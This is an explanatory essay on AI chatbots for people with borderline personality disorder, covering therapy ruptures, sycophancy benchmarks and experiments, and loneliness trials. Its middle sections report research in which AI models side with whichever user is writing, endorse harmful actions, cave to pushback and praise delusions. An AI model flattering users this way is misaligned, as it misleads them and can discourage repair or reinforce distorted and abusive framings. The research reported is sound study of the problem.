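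But these trials tested DBT as a whole, so they don't show how much of its benefit comes from making the therapist's response depend on what the patient does. A treatment with a different emphasis may work as well. ReachMD's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy vs Schema Therapy for Borderline Personality Disorder* (2026) reports on 204 adults who improved substantially over three years, with no significant difference between DBT and schema therapy. Schema therapists put more weight on giving patients, within professional limits, some of the care they missed as children.

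### Rupture and repair

No therapist is steady all the time. A therapist may forget something important or sound irritated on the phone, and a patient who expects rejection notices. Psychotherapy researchers call the result a rupture, meaning a breakdown in collaboration or a strain in the bond between therapist and patient. Some patients respond by complaining or attacking, while others withdraw, which is easier to miss. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) reproduces part of a session with a 16-year-old with BPD who answers question after question with some version of "I do not know." Eventually the therapist remarks that they seem to be stuck and asks whether the questions feel like pressure.

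In a repair, the therapist notices the rupture, brings it up and explores with the patient what she needed. Many researchers think this is itself treatment, not just maintenance. A patient who has learned that anger ends relationships finds that someone she got angry with is still there the following week and willing to talk about it.

A meta-analysis by Eubanks and colleagues, which Schenk and colleagues summarize, gives the best estimate of how much repair matters. Across 11 studies and 1,314 patients, repair had a correlation of 0.29 with better outcomes (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47), slightly stronger than the link between sensitive parenting and secure attachment. The correlation was only 0.13, and not significant, when researchers measured repair in early sessions, but 0.38 when they measured it over the whole treatment. Patients who are already getting better probably find it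 easier to make up with their therapist, which may explain part of the correlation.

The evidence from BPD itself is thin and mixed. Schenk's team analyzed the complete treatment of ten adolescents and found at least one rupture in 72% of sessions. Therapists tried to repair the same proportion of ruptures with adolescents who dropped out as with those who stayed. Another study suggests that how far a repair goes may matter more than how many there are, though it compared only three adolescents who recovered with three who did not. The therapists of the recovered patients more often went beyond acknowledging the problem to negotiate a way through it and change the pattern behind it.

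Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, pooled four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures went with worse outcomes (a correlation of −0.21). They didn't test whether repairing the ruptures changes this. Only one of the studies was on BPD, with 44 young people. In that study, ruptures in the third session went with less improvement in social functioning, while ruptures in the fifteenth went with more. With so few patients, this difference could easily be chance, and ruptures in either session went with less improvement in BPD symptoms. Still, it would make sense if quarreling with someone you have known for months were safer than quarreling with someone you have just met.

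A developer therefore shouldn't make an AI unreliable to give users practice at coping with disappointment. The erratic AI in Mara's evening causes repeated ruptures and never repairs them. Not everyone needs repair as treatment. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose an as yet untested scheme that makes repair the main mechanism for some patients, a supplement for others, and no part of treatment for the rest, depending on how each person tends to handle ruptures.

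### The stoic helper and the well-intended accommodator

Liljedahl and colleagues interviewed 17 psychologists in Sweden's public psychiatric clinics about how an AI might fit into DBT for people with BPD. The psychologists had practiced DBT for an average of 6.4 years, and 15 of them worked in programs with phone coaching. Ten used AI chatbots at least weekly, and four never used them. The interviews took place in the first half of 2025 and lasted 51 minutes on average. The interviewers asked about an imaginary AI, rather than one the psychologists had tried for the study, and let the psychologists decide what it should be allowed to do.

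Many of the psychologists thought of phone coaching. Patients often need it at night, when their therapists aren't available, and some never call because they don't want to be a burden. An AI wouldn't tire of repeating the same thing to a patient who needed to hear it many times, and it could explain a skill again to someone who had left the group confused. The researchers call this imagined AI "the stoic helper" and point out that it often had the qualities the psychologists found hard to sustain in their own work. Phone coaching is one of the parts of DBT that clinics deliver least, partly because it strains therapists, so some of the enthusiasm may be about what would help therapists.

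The psychologists also described an AI that does harm by being helpful, which the researchers call "the well-intended accommodator". One worried that patients would use the AI as an external part of their minds and never learn the skills themselves, and asked what would happen if they lost access to the AI. Another feared it would be "too good at validating the invalid" and said that patients need people who disagree with them. A third pointed out that many people with BPD already struggle to know what is good for them without deferring to someone else.

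These worries stem from a problem the researchers call AI functional ambiguity. Nobody can reliably tell whether a particular AI response supports change or keeps the problem going, because the wording may be the same in both cases. Mara's repeated question is an easy case, because the AI only has to remember the last twenty minutes. If she instead asked once a night for three weeks, the AI would have to remember those nights, know what she was trying to change, and judge whether she was coping better or just seeking more reassurance. Liljedahl and colleagues acknowledge that therapists get this wrong too, but they expect an AI in doubt to fall back on agreement, and so to reinforce a behavior when a therapist would hold back.

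An AI might also come between a patient and her therapist. One psychologist doubted that a patient who idealizes people and splits them into good and bad would see the AI as only a supplement. She could easily decide that the AI, which talks to her for hours a day, is good and her therapist is bad. Some of the psychologists wanted therapist and patient to establish trust before introducing any AI. They also wanted the AI to become less directive as treatment went on, so that responsibility returned to the patient.

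Seventeen people gave these opinions about a product that didn't exist. The first author is a DBT psychologist who is developing an AI prototype, and the two pictures are his team's interpretation, not a count of views. The psychologists are probably right about when reassurance harms people with BPD, since they see this harm in their work. They had much less basis for judging whether an AI could learn to recognize when reassurance would be harmful, and the systems available in early 2025 were far weaker than today's.

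### Trials, surveys and anecdotes

No trial or cohort study appears to have examined people with BPD using generative AI chatbots. In a paper published in September 2026, Liljedahl and colleagues knew of no research on conversational AI in BPD or in DBT. CTBH, a research center, summarizes the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The summary lists 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and no BPD group.

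Surveys of patients have the same gap. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, questioned 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic, and 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 121 who had turned to one in a personal crisis, 82 found it unhelpful. This is discouraging for anyone hoping a general chatbot can replace coaching calls. However, the researchers didn't report on personality disorders as a group, and good coaching may also feel unhelpful to someone hoping for reassurance.

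The closest thing to a direct test is a trial by Assmann and colleagues of priovi, a digital program, in 580 people with BPD. Priovi leads users through simulated dialogues and exercises from schema therapy, with no therapist involved. After three months, BPD symptoms had fallen somewhat more in the group with access to priovi than in the group without it (0.24 standard deviations). Patients in the priovi group reported 7 suicide attempts and the others 21. They also reported more hospital stays at the six-month assessment, 47 against 26, although the trial's main analysis found no significant difference. GAIA, the company behind priovi, funded the trial, and its researchers helped design it.

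Priovi is dependable, but it isn't much like an AI companion. The program recommends two half-hour sessions a week, and patients used it for less than five hours in total over the three months. They couldn't spend hours asking it for reassurance about a partner. The program also produced no significant improvement in social and work-related functioning, the trial's closest measure of transfer. Assmann and colleagues point out a similar weakness in psychotherapy for BPD, which improves functioning much less than symptoms. GAIA has since registered a trial of another program for BPD, with a planned 470 patients, according to FindATrial's *Evaluating a digital health app for Borderline Personality Disorder*.

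The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Public Source, a nonprofit newsroom in Pittsburgh, interviewed Jeremy Carter, who has BPD and depression. He said a chatbot helps him reframe thoughts that used to trap him for days and has helped him step back from suicide a few times. He also said he has used it dangerously in his darkest periods and tells it things he keeps from his therapist. When an earlier therapist told him to stop using chatbots, he fired that therapist and found one who supported it. He may have been right to leave, but he and the therapist might also have worked through the rupture, and it is easier to walk away when a chatbot is always there to talk to.

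Rickman gives another account in *How AI Helped Me Understand My Personality Disorder When Therapy Couldn’t*, though he doesn't specify which personality disorder he has. He liked being able to write at ten at night, return hours later and find the same calm voice. He also trained the AI to tell him to pause or to save something for tomorrow, much as a DBT therapist might. Then his use became obsessive. He reached for his phone in the middle of conversations with his wife and felt guilty about neglecting the AI when he didn't write. He also carried his expectations of the AI into his friendship with his best friend, writing as though messaging a chatbot and expecting perfect replies that no friend could give.

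Psychiatrists' accounts are similarly mixed. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) analyzed written answers from 311 psychiatrists in South Korea. One described a patient who had rarely confided in anyone but, after using a chatbot, became more open in treatment and tried new ways of behaving with people. Another patient improved after asking ChatGPT to help organize their feelings rather than comfort them. But other patients talked to a chatbot for most of the day, or said that it understood them better than their families did. One psychiatrist had noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, though the relapses may have caused the increase.

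Kim and colleagues summarize the psychiatrists' view of AI as tireless but "relationally thin". Patients seemed to do better when they used it in a limited way and brought the results back to a person. That could simply mean that healthier patients use AI more moderately. The survey also asked for memorable experiences, which leaves out uneventful use, and it wasn't specifically about BPD.

### Repair with an AI that cannot be hurt

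Suppose the AI misreads one of Mara's messages, she calls it useless, and it apologizes. A skeptic would say that this isn't a repair, because the AI had nothing to lose. A partner or therapist could stay away after a quarrel, so their return tells Mara something about what she means to them, while an AI comes back by default. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* cites a related argument that AI may emulate some functions of close relationships without reciprocity, mutual obligation or sacrifice.

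This objection is weakest when the AI made the mistake. Many ruptures are failures of collaboration, which the AI can repair without having feelings. It can find out what it misunderstood, admit the error and do something different, and Mara can learn that a complaint sometimes works. She will learn this only if the AI doesn't apologize for everything, because if it gives in whenever she is angry, she can't tell from its apology whether she had a point.

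The skeptic has a stronger case when Mara has hurt someone. She could insult an AI all evening and find it just as friendly in the morning, so she gets no practice at facing someone she has hurt. One of the Swedish psychologists thought that an AI should set limits with a destructive patient by acknowledging her anger but telling her that she can't talk to it that way. This might at least teach her what other people wouldn't accept. The AI shouldn't go further and act wounded, because that would work much like the companion apps' guilt appeals. Rickman reported feeling guilty but didn't mention any such appeal.

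Szalai sees an advantage in the same limitation. She argues that dealing with other people may be the hardest part of therapy for someone with BPD, because the patient mistrusts the therapist's motives and the relationship itself can make it harder to reflect. An AI could take on some of the work, such as pointing out that the patient described a friend as wonderful in one story and heartless in the next. Szalai wrote in 2020 about technology that didn't yet exist, and her proposal still included a human therapist. A patient who did all her therapy with an AI would also avoid the ruptures that may be part of what helps, judging by the evidence on repair.

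The better reply to the skeptic is that an AI can coach someone through repairing a rift with another person. Mara's partner has said he will call in the morning. Before he does, the AI could help her work out how to take back what she said without adding that he started it, and how to raise his lateness separately. It could also prepare her in case he is still angry. Then she talks to him, and unlike the AI, he can be hurt and can decide whether to forgive her. The AI has heard only her side, which limits what it can safely say about him. It should also ask whether she is safe with him before it helps her make up.

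Some evidence suggests people can benefit from this sort of help. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 258 people to a single session with a relationship-support chatbot or to a writing task about seeing a conflict differently. They report improvements on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction and communication. But improvement over time doesn't show that the chatbot was better than the writing task, and a single session is very different from months of support for someone who fears abandonment.

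People can also come to depend on coaching. Hilary Rushton, a psychologist interviewed by Public Source, has patients with histories of abuse who ask chatbots whether a potential partner is safe, and she doubts that they can learn to trust themselves this way. The Swedish psychologists wanted an AI that becomes less directive, and that would apply here too. It might draft an apology with Mara after the first quarrel, comment on her own draft after the next, and by the fifth suggest that she talk to her partner first.

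## Agreement with the user's side of a conflict

Suppose Mara's partner also writes to an AI that night, from his brother's house, and uses the same model she did. He writes that he lost track of time at work and forgot to call, and that when he got home she told him he had never loved her. They are describing the same evening, but her account starts with the dinner and his starts with the accusation.

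A model with stable standards would give Mara and her partner compatible answers. It could tell both of them that he should have called and that her accusation was unfair, though it might be gentler with each about their own mistake. A sycophantic model would tell Mara that she had every right to accuse him, and tell her partner that nobody should have to come home to an accusation like that. Each would find the model consistent because it always agrees with them. Users would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two answers, which they can rarely do.

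### The two-partner test

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' verdicts on both sides of 1,591 conflicts. The conflicts came from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. Readers had cleared the writer of every post selected. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, retell each story from the point of view of the person at fault, then asked 11 models for only a verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of conflicts. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 22%.

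A model that tossed a coin for every verdict would clear both people 25% of the time, so the average is well above chance. But a low score doesn't prove that a model has stable standards, because one that blamed everybody would score zero. The retelling also seems to have inflated the figures. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, which still left a substantial problem.

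The test works best for conflicts in which one person is mostly at fault. Mara and her partner each did something wrong, so a model could tell both of them that they were partly at fault without contradicting itself.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 of these pairs with models available in spring 2026. They submitted each pair through both the consumer app and the API, which software developers use to connect to the models.

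| Model | Cleared both people, consumer app | Cleared both people, API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

The API figures are not clearly better than the older models' scores. Most sycophancy research tests models through the API, so it probably understates how much sycophancy someone like Mara would encounter in three of these four products. Companies add their own instructions and features to their apps, but the study couldn't show which of these caused the difference between the apps and the API.

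Klem and Peters also ran every pair through the apps three times and got the same outcome each time in 91% of cases. A model can therefore produce highly repeatable outcomes without having stable standards.

These tests used single messages, but people tend to argue back. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave two models short prompts about romantic problems and followed each reply with "Are you sure?" The models accepted the user's premises and took the user's side more often in their second replies. The change was much larger for GPT-5 Mini than for Gemini 3 Flash.

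Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back more often in relationship conversations. Across all guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Part of that gap may come from the measure, which counted giving in to pushback as sycophancy, since this can only happen when a user pushes back.

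Some other measures of sycophancy are less useful here because they count warmth as sycophancy. ELEPHANT also scores whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, and the models did this for both sides in 60% of conflicts. That may not be a fault, since Mara and her partner could both be hurt. *FIGS* (2026), a newer sycophancy test, includes replies written to be as cold as possible. These replies passed ELEPHANT's scoring, but most of them left out validation that the facts warranted.

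### Effects on apology and repair

Many of the same researchers then studied how agreement affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 11 models with human advisers on three sets of prompts. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 forum posts in one set, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The human rate for those posts was zero only because the researchers had selected posts judged that way.

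They then ran three experiments with US adults. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an agreeable or a critical AI over eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or try to repair the situation. The table shows how much the ratings of those who received agreeable replies differed from the ratings of those who received critical ones.

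| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own conflicts. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

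The AI's verdict on the conflict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make up, but a warm, human-like style made no detectable difference to either. This suggests that developers could make an AI honest with Mara without making it cold.

People rated the agreeable AI's replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many called it objective or fair, and participants who saw their adviser as more objective were more swayed by its agreement. Warning people about sycophancy may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence (2026)*, 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic AI. Some saw a banner warning that the AI was sycophantic. The banner changed what people thought of the AI but not its influence on them.

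The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so agreement may have made people more self-righteous, or criticism may have made them more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

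This counts against the idea that flattery alone turns people against their partners. However, Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which would shrink any difference between the effects of neutral and flattering replies. Either way, an AI that tells people when they are at fault should make more of them willing to apologize, and polite neutrality may not be enough to do this.

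Agreement could also harm a relationship without making anyone angrier. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeable or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand, although the effect was weaker for romantic partners than for friends and family.

The team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. People assigned to the agreeable AI became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). After an evening with an AI that readily agreed with her, Mara might find her partner's call the next morning more tiring, even if she thought no worse of him.

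### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers commonly train chat models with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chat model until that second model scores its replies highly. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the training repeatedly rewards agreement.

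People who rate AI replies seem to slightly prefer ones that validate the user. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice in datasets used to train models on raters' preferences. The preferred replies validated the user in 38% of cases and the rejected ones in 33%. Preferred replies were also vaguer, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, so raters' preferences probably don't explain every kind of sycophancy.

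The method has a further problem in a quarrel, because Mara's partner doesn't rate the reply that Mara gets. If both of them use the model and each rates their own conversation, telling both that they were right could earn better ratings from both than telling them the truth.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that ratings capture satisfaction during a conversation and so miss damage to a relationship that builds up later, outside the conversation.

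Many people prefer an agreeable AI, but many others do not. When 500 people in the research by Ibrahim and colleagues tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. That is well above an even three-way split. Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, after the company added training scenarios in which users push back.

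### Swings between idealizing and condemning

Someone who alternates between idealizing and condemning a partner can argue both sides of a conflict at different times. Suppose Mara and her partner quarrel about his lateness. On Friday she writes that he has always used her. On Sunday, after they have made up, she writes that he is the kindest man she has ever met and that the quarrel was all her fault. A sycophantic AI agrees both times. On Friday it could encourage her to leave a man she will want back by Sunday, and on Sunday it could discourage her from raising his lateness, which really does bother her. A friend who had heard both accounts would probably point out that they contradict each other.

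The claim that sycophancy is worse for people with unstable relationships is an inference. The experiments recruited from the general public, and although the effects held across personality traits, a general trait such as agreeableness is a poor guide to someone's fear of abandonment. The effect may also be smaller for these people, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, where opinions could more easily change. At nine o'clock Mara is already certain that her partner is a liar, so agreement can't make her much more certain. The greater harm to her may be that nobody questions the idea before she acts on it.

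Clinical research on delusions offers some indirect support. Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026) describes psychiatrists who sent chatbots messages showing clear signs of delusional thinking. The chatbots responded appropriately about half the time, and about as often they praised the delusion and gave advice for acting on it. In one message, a fictional woman said a clone had replaced her husband, and ChatGPT offered to help her spot the clues. The psychiatrists suspect that such replies reinforce distorted thinking in people already prone to it, but they say larger studies are needed. Psychosis is also very different from an angry person's conviction that their partner never cared.

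### Abuse and the need to be believed

Self-doubt and willingness to reconcile, which the research on apology treats as good, can be dangerous for someone whose partner is abusive. Abusers often persuade their partners that they imagined the abuse or brought it on themselves. When a victim finally describes what is happening, she may need someone to believe her, and an AI that asks her to consider her partner's side could sound just like him. The experiments don't cover her situation. Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint of their study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), that they asked for relatively low-stakes conflicts, partly to spare participants distress.

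This is a good argument against an AI that always looks for fault on both sides, but a much weaker one for sycophancy, because an AI that accepts every user's account also accepts an abuser's. An abuser might write that his girlfriend was hysterical and that he took her phone only to calm her down. In one set of prompts, Cheng and colleagues gave models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including deceiving people and damaging relationships, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

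Sycophancy can harm the victim too. If she writes that she keeps provoking him, an AI that accepts her framing will help her avoid provoking him. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of advice that was too soft. A person wrote about a partner who seemed to lie about everything and had stolen their medication. A human adviser told them to end the relationship, while GPT-4o suggested open communication and encouraging the partner to get professional help.

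An AI that judges everyone by the same standards will still blame one person more than the other when the facts are lopsided. Suppose that when Mara complains about the cold dinner, her partner takes her phone and stands in front of the door. The AI should tell her that this is wrong and that her anger doesn't excuse it. It should ask whether she is safe and tell her where she can get help, and it should not help her draft an apology. If her partner describes doing this, the AI should tell him it was wrong, however much he says she provoked him.

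The AI has only the user's account of the conflict. Anthropic considers it sycophantic to tell a user, based on that alone, that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. This is reasonable, because gaslighting involves intent, which the AI can't observe. But a woman whose partner really is gaslighting her could take the AI's caution as more disbelief.

The AI can avoid much of this by judging what she says he did instead of diagnosing him. It can tell her that nobody should block her way out of a room, without cross-examining her about whether it happened. It also needs less certainty to offer help than to condemn her partner. She loses very little by getting a helpline number she doesn't need, but withholding one she does need could have severe consequences.

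Some abuse will still look like an ordinary quarrel, because control over a partner can build up through acts that each seem minor. A man who comes home two hours late without calling may be thoughtless, or he may be punishing his partner for seeing a friend the night before. The AI can't tell which from the lateness alone, so when it asks about safety, it should ask whether she is afraid of him and whether he tries to keep her away from other people.

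## Short-term relief and lasting change in loneliness

Suppose Mara talks to an AI for fifteen minutes on the night her partner stays at his brother's, and feels less alone when she puts her phone down. The AI has given her some relief, but she may be just as lonely the next evening. To learn whether it has made a lasting difference, researchers would have to ask her weeks later, when she hasn't just been talking to it. They have repeatedly found that chatbots bring relief, but have much less evidence of lasting change.

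### How researchers measure loneliness

Most relevant studies use some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about experiences such as feeling left out or lacking companionship. The full version has 20 items, and researchers often shorten it to eight or three.

The same questionnaire items can measure a passing feeling or a lasting condition, depending on their wording and timing. If a researcher asks Mara how left out she feels right now, her answer could change a lot over fifteen minutes. If the researcher asks how often she feels left out, she has to think back over days or weeks, so one good conversation shouldn't change her answer much.

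Loneliness also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new students making friends. The result of a trial therefore depends heavily on what the comparison group does instead of using a chatbot.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The best evidence of short-term relief comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a friendly chatbot called Jessie and asked people how lonely they felt at that moment, before and after they talked to it for 15 minutes. Other participants chatted with a stranger, watched YouTube or did nothing. The researchers told some people that Jessie was human and, from that group, analyzed only those who believed it.

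| Activity | People analyzed | Loneliness before (0–100) | Loneliness after (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented as an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot, mistaken for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the human stranger both reduced loneliness by roughly 7 points. But the groups were small, so the true effects could differ by several points in either direction. The stranger was another online survey participant, so the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot would compare with a friend.

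People who mistook the chatbot for a human improved by about 10 points. This is weak evidence that believing in a human listener helps, because the researchers had to drop the 63% who weren't fooled, and the remaining people may have had better conversations.

Another experiment examined which qualities of the chatbot helped. The researchers randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, which all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 but had different instructions. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal, unemotional assistant lowered it by 2.1. The third chatbot, which would only do arithmetic, convert units and correct grammar, made no significant difference.

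All three chatbots answered whenever people wrote to them, and the one that did arithmetic was probably the most predictable. Dependability was therefore not enough to relieve loneliness, at least over 15 minutes.

The companion differed most from the other chatbots in how heard people felt, meaning how much they felt it had listened with understanding and respect. They rated it 71 out of 100 on this, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. Feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of the difference in relief as the chatbots' conversational competence did. However, people rated how heard they felt and how lonely they were in the same questionnaire, so a good mood could have improved both ratings. The evidence that instructing a chatbot to be caring increased relief is therefore stronger than the evidence that feeling heard was the reason.

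Asking people about loneliness before they talk to a friendly chatbot might hint at the answer the researchers want, so in another experiment they asked 713 people only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that distraction and self-disclosure alone don't explain the benefit.

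### Relief that did not accumulate

The longest of these experiments lasted a week. The analysis included 314 people who talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The companion remembered details from earlier conversations, so it could ask how something had turned out.

On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day, then smaller and roughly constant for the rest of the week. People didn't seem to tire of the chatbot quickly enough to lose the benefit.

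The relief did not accumulate from day to day. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group, but it fell by about 1.4 points a day among people who had no chatbot, so the gradual decline can't be credited to the conversations. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily questions as a form of care. De Freitas has since described the relief as acute rather than durable.

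The researchers narrowed their conclusion accordingly. In the 2024 draft, they wrote that AI companions can reduce loneliness over a day and a week. In the published version, which Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, they refer instead to "momentary feelings of loneliness."

For Mara, six points of relief at eleven at night could still be worth having, and might be enough to stop her from sending a message she would regret. But these experiments give no reason to expect that a week of such nights would leave her less lonely the following week.

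### Two weeks with Sam or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychology researcher at the University of British Columbia (UBC), led the trial that comes closest to testing consistent support. Her team recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have just left their friends and families. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with an AI friend called Sam, some texted another first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day.

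Sam was dependable in most of the ways a friend could be. It was always available, listened actively, validated students' feelings and checked in on them. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that her team had instructed Sam to behave like a perfect roommate who always listens and doesn't judge. The human partners only had to send at least one meaningful message a day, and could otherwise chat as they liked.

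Students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the changes as percentages:

| Daily activity | Reduction in loneliness |
|---|---|
| Texting a fellow student | About 9% |
| Chatting with Sam | About 2% |
| Writing one sentence | About 2% |

A student who scored 40 at the start would therefore finish at about 36 after texting a peer and about 39 after either of the other activities. The benefit of texting a peer is modest, but it took little effort, since students in both chat groups exchanged only about eight to ten messages a day.

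Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing their sentence, which fits the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. But only the students with human partners felt less isolated and more positive than they had at the start.

The researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the students who had been writing. About a third of the students with human partners also exchanged contact details.

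De Freitas raises two objections to this comparison. One is that the human partners had met briefly in person before they started texting, which could have given them a head start. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, confirms that they met in the laboratory. This is a good objection because a student who has seen their partner's face knows that they might run into each other on campus. Li's team could test it by pairing students who have never met.

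His other objection is that it was unclear whether the chatbot, Sam, remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that it did. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had given Sam a memory so that it could bring up, for example, a barbecue a student had mentioned three days before. So a lack of memory probably doesn't explain why Sam had so little effect.

Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to someone whose loneliness is severe or long-standing. They had less room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because students in the same situation did improve when they texted a person.

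### Trials lasting weeks or months

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger and longer trial, but designed it to answer a different question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, which produced over 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

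An early version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reported small differences between conditions. For example, voice users were slightly less lonely at the end than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. In the later version, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the conditions on loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warmer AI made no detectable difference to social health after four weeks.

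Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including greater loneliness. This finding is only correlational, because the researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and let them decide whether to use it longer. Average daily use ranged from about one minute to nearly 28 minutes.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonely used the chatbot more. But this adjustment doesn't account for events during the month, such as a breakup that makes someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

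The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In the early version, participants on the whole became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes.

A much larger experiment did compare chatbot users with people who carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper from the research network CESifo in which half of 12,365 French adults had personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days. They enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the other group. With so many participants, researchers can detect even a very small change, so the result is stronger evidence that chatbots didn't help than that they did much harm.

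In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for three weeks or played word games. According to De Freitas's summary, the companion had no overall effect on people's loneliness or relationships. By their own account, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like were more influenced by it in how they dealt with others.

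Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the wellness app Flourish for six weeks or to join a waitlist. Both groups became less lonely over the semester, but the students with the app improved slightly more.

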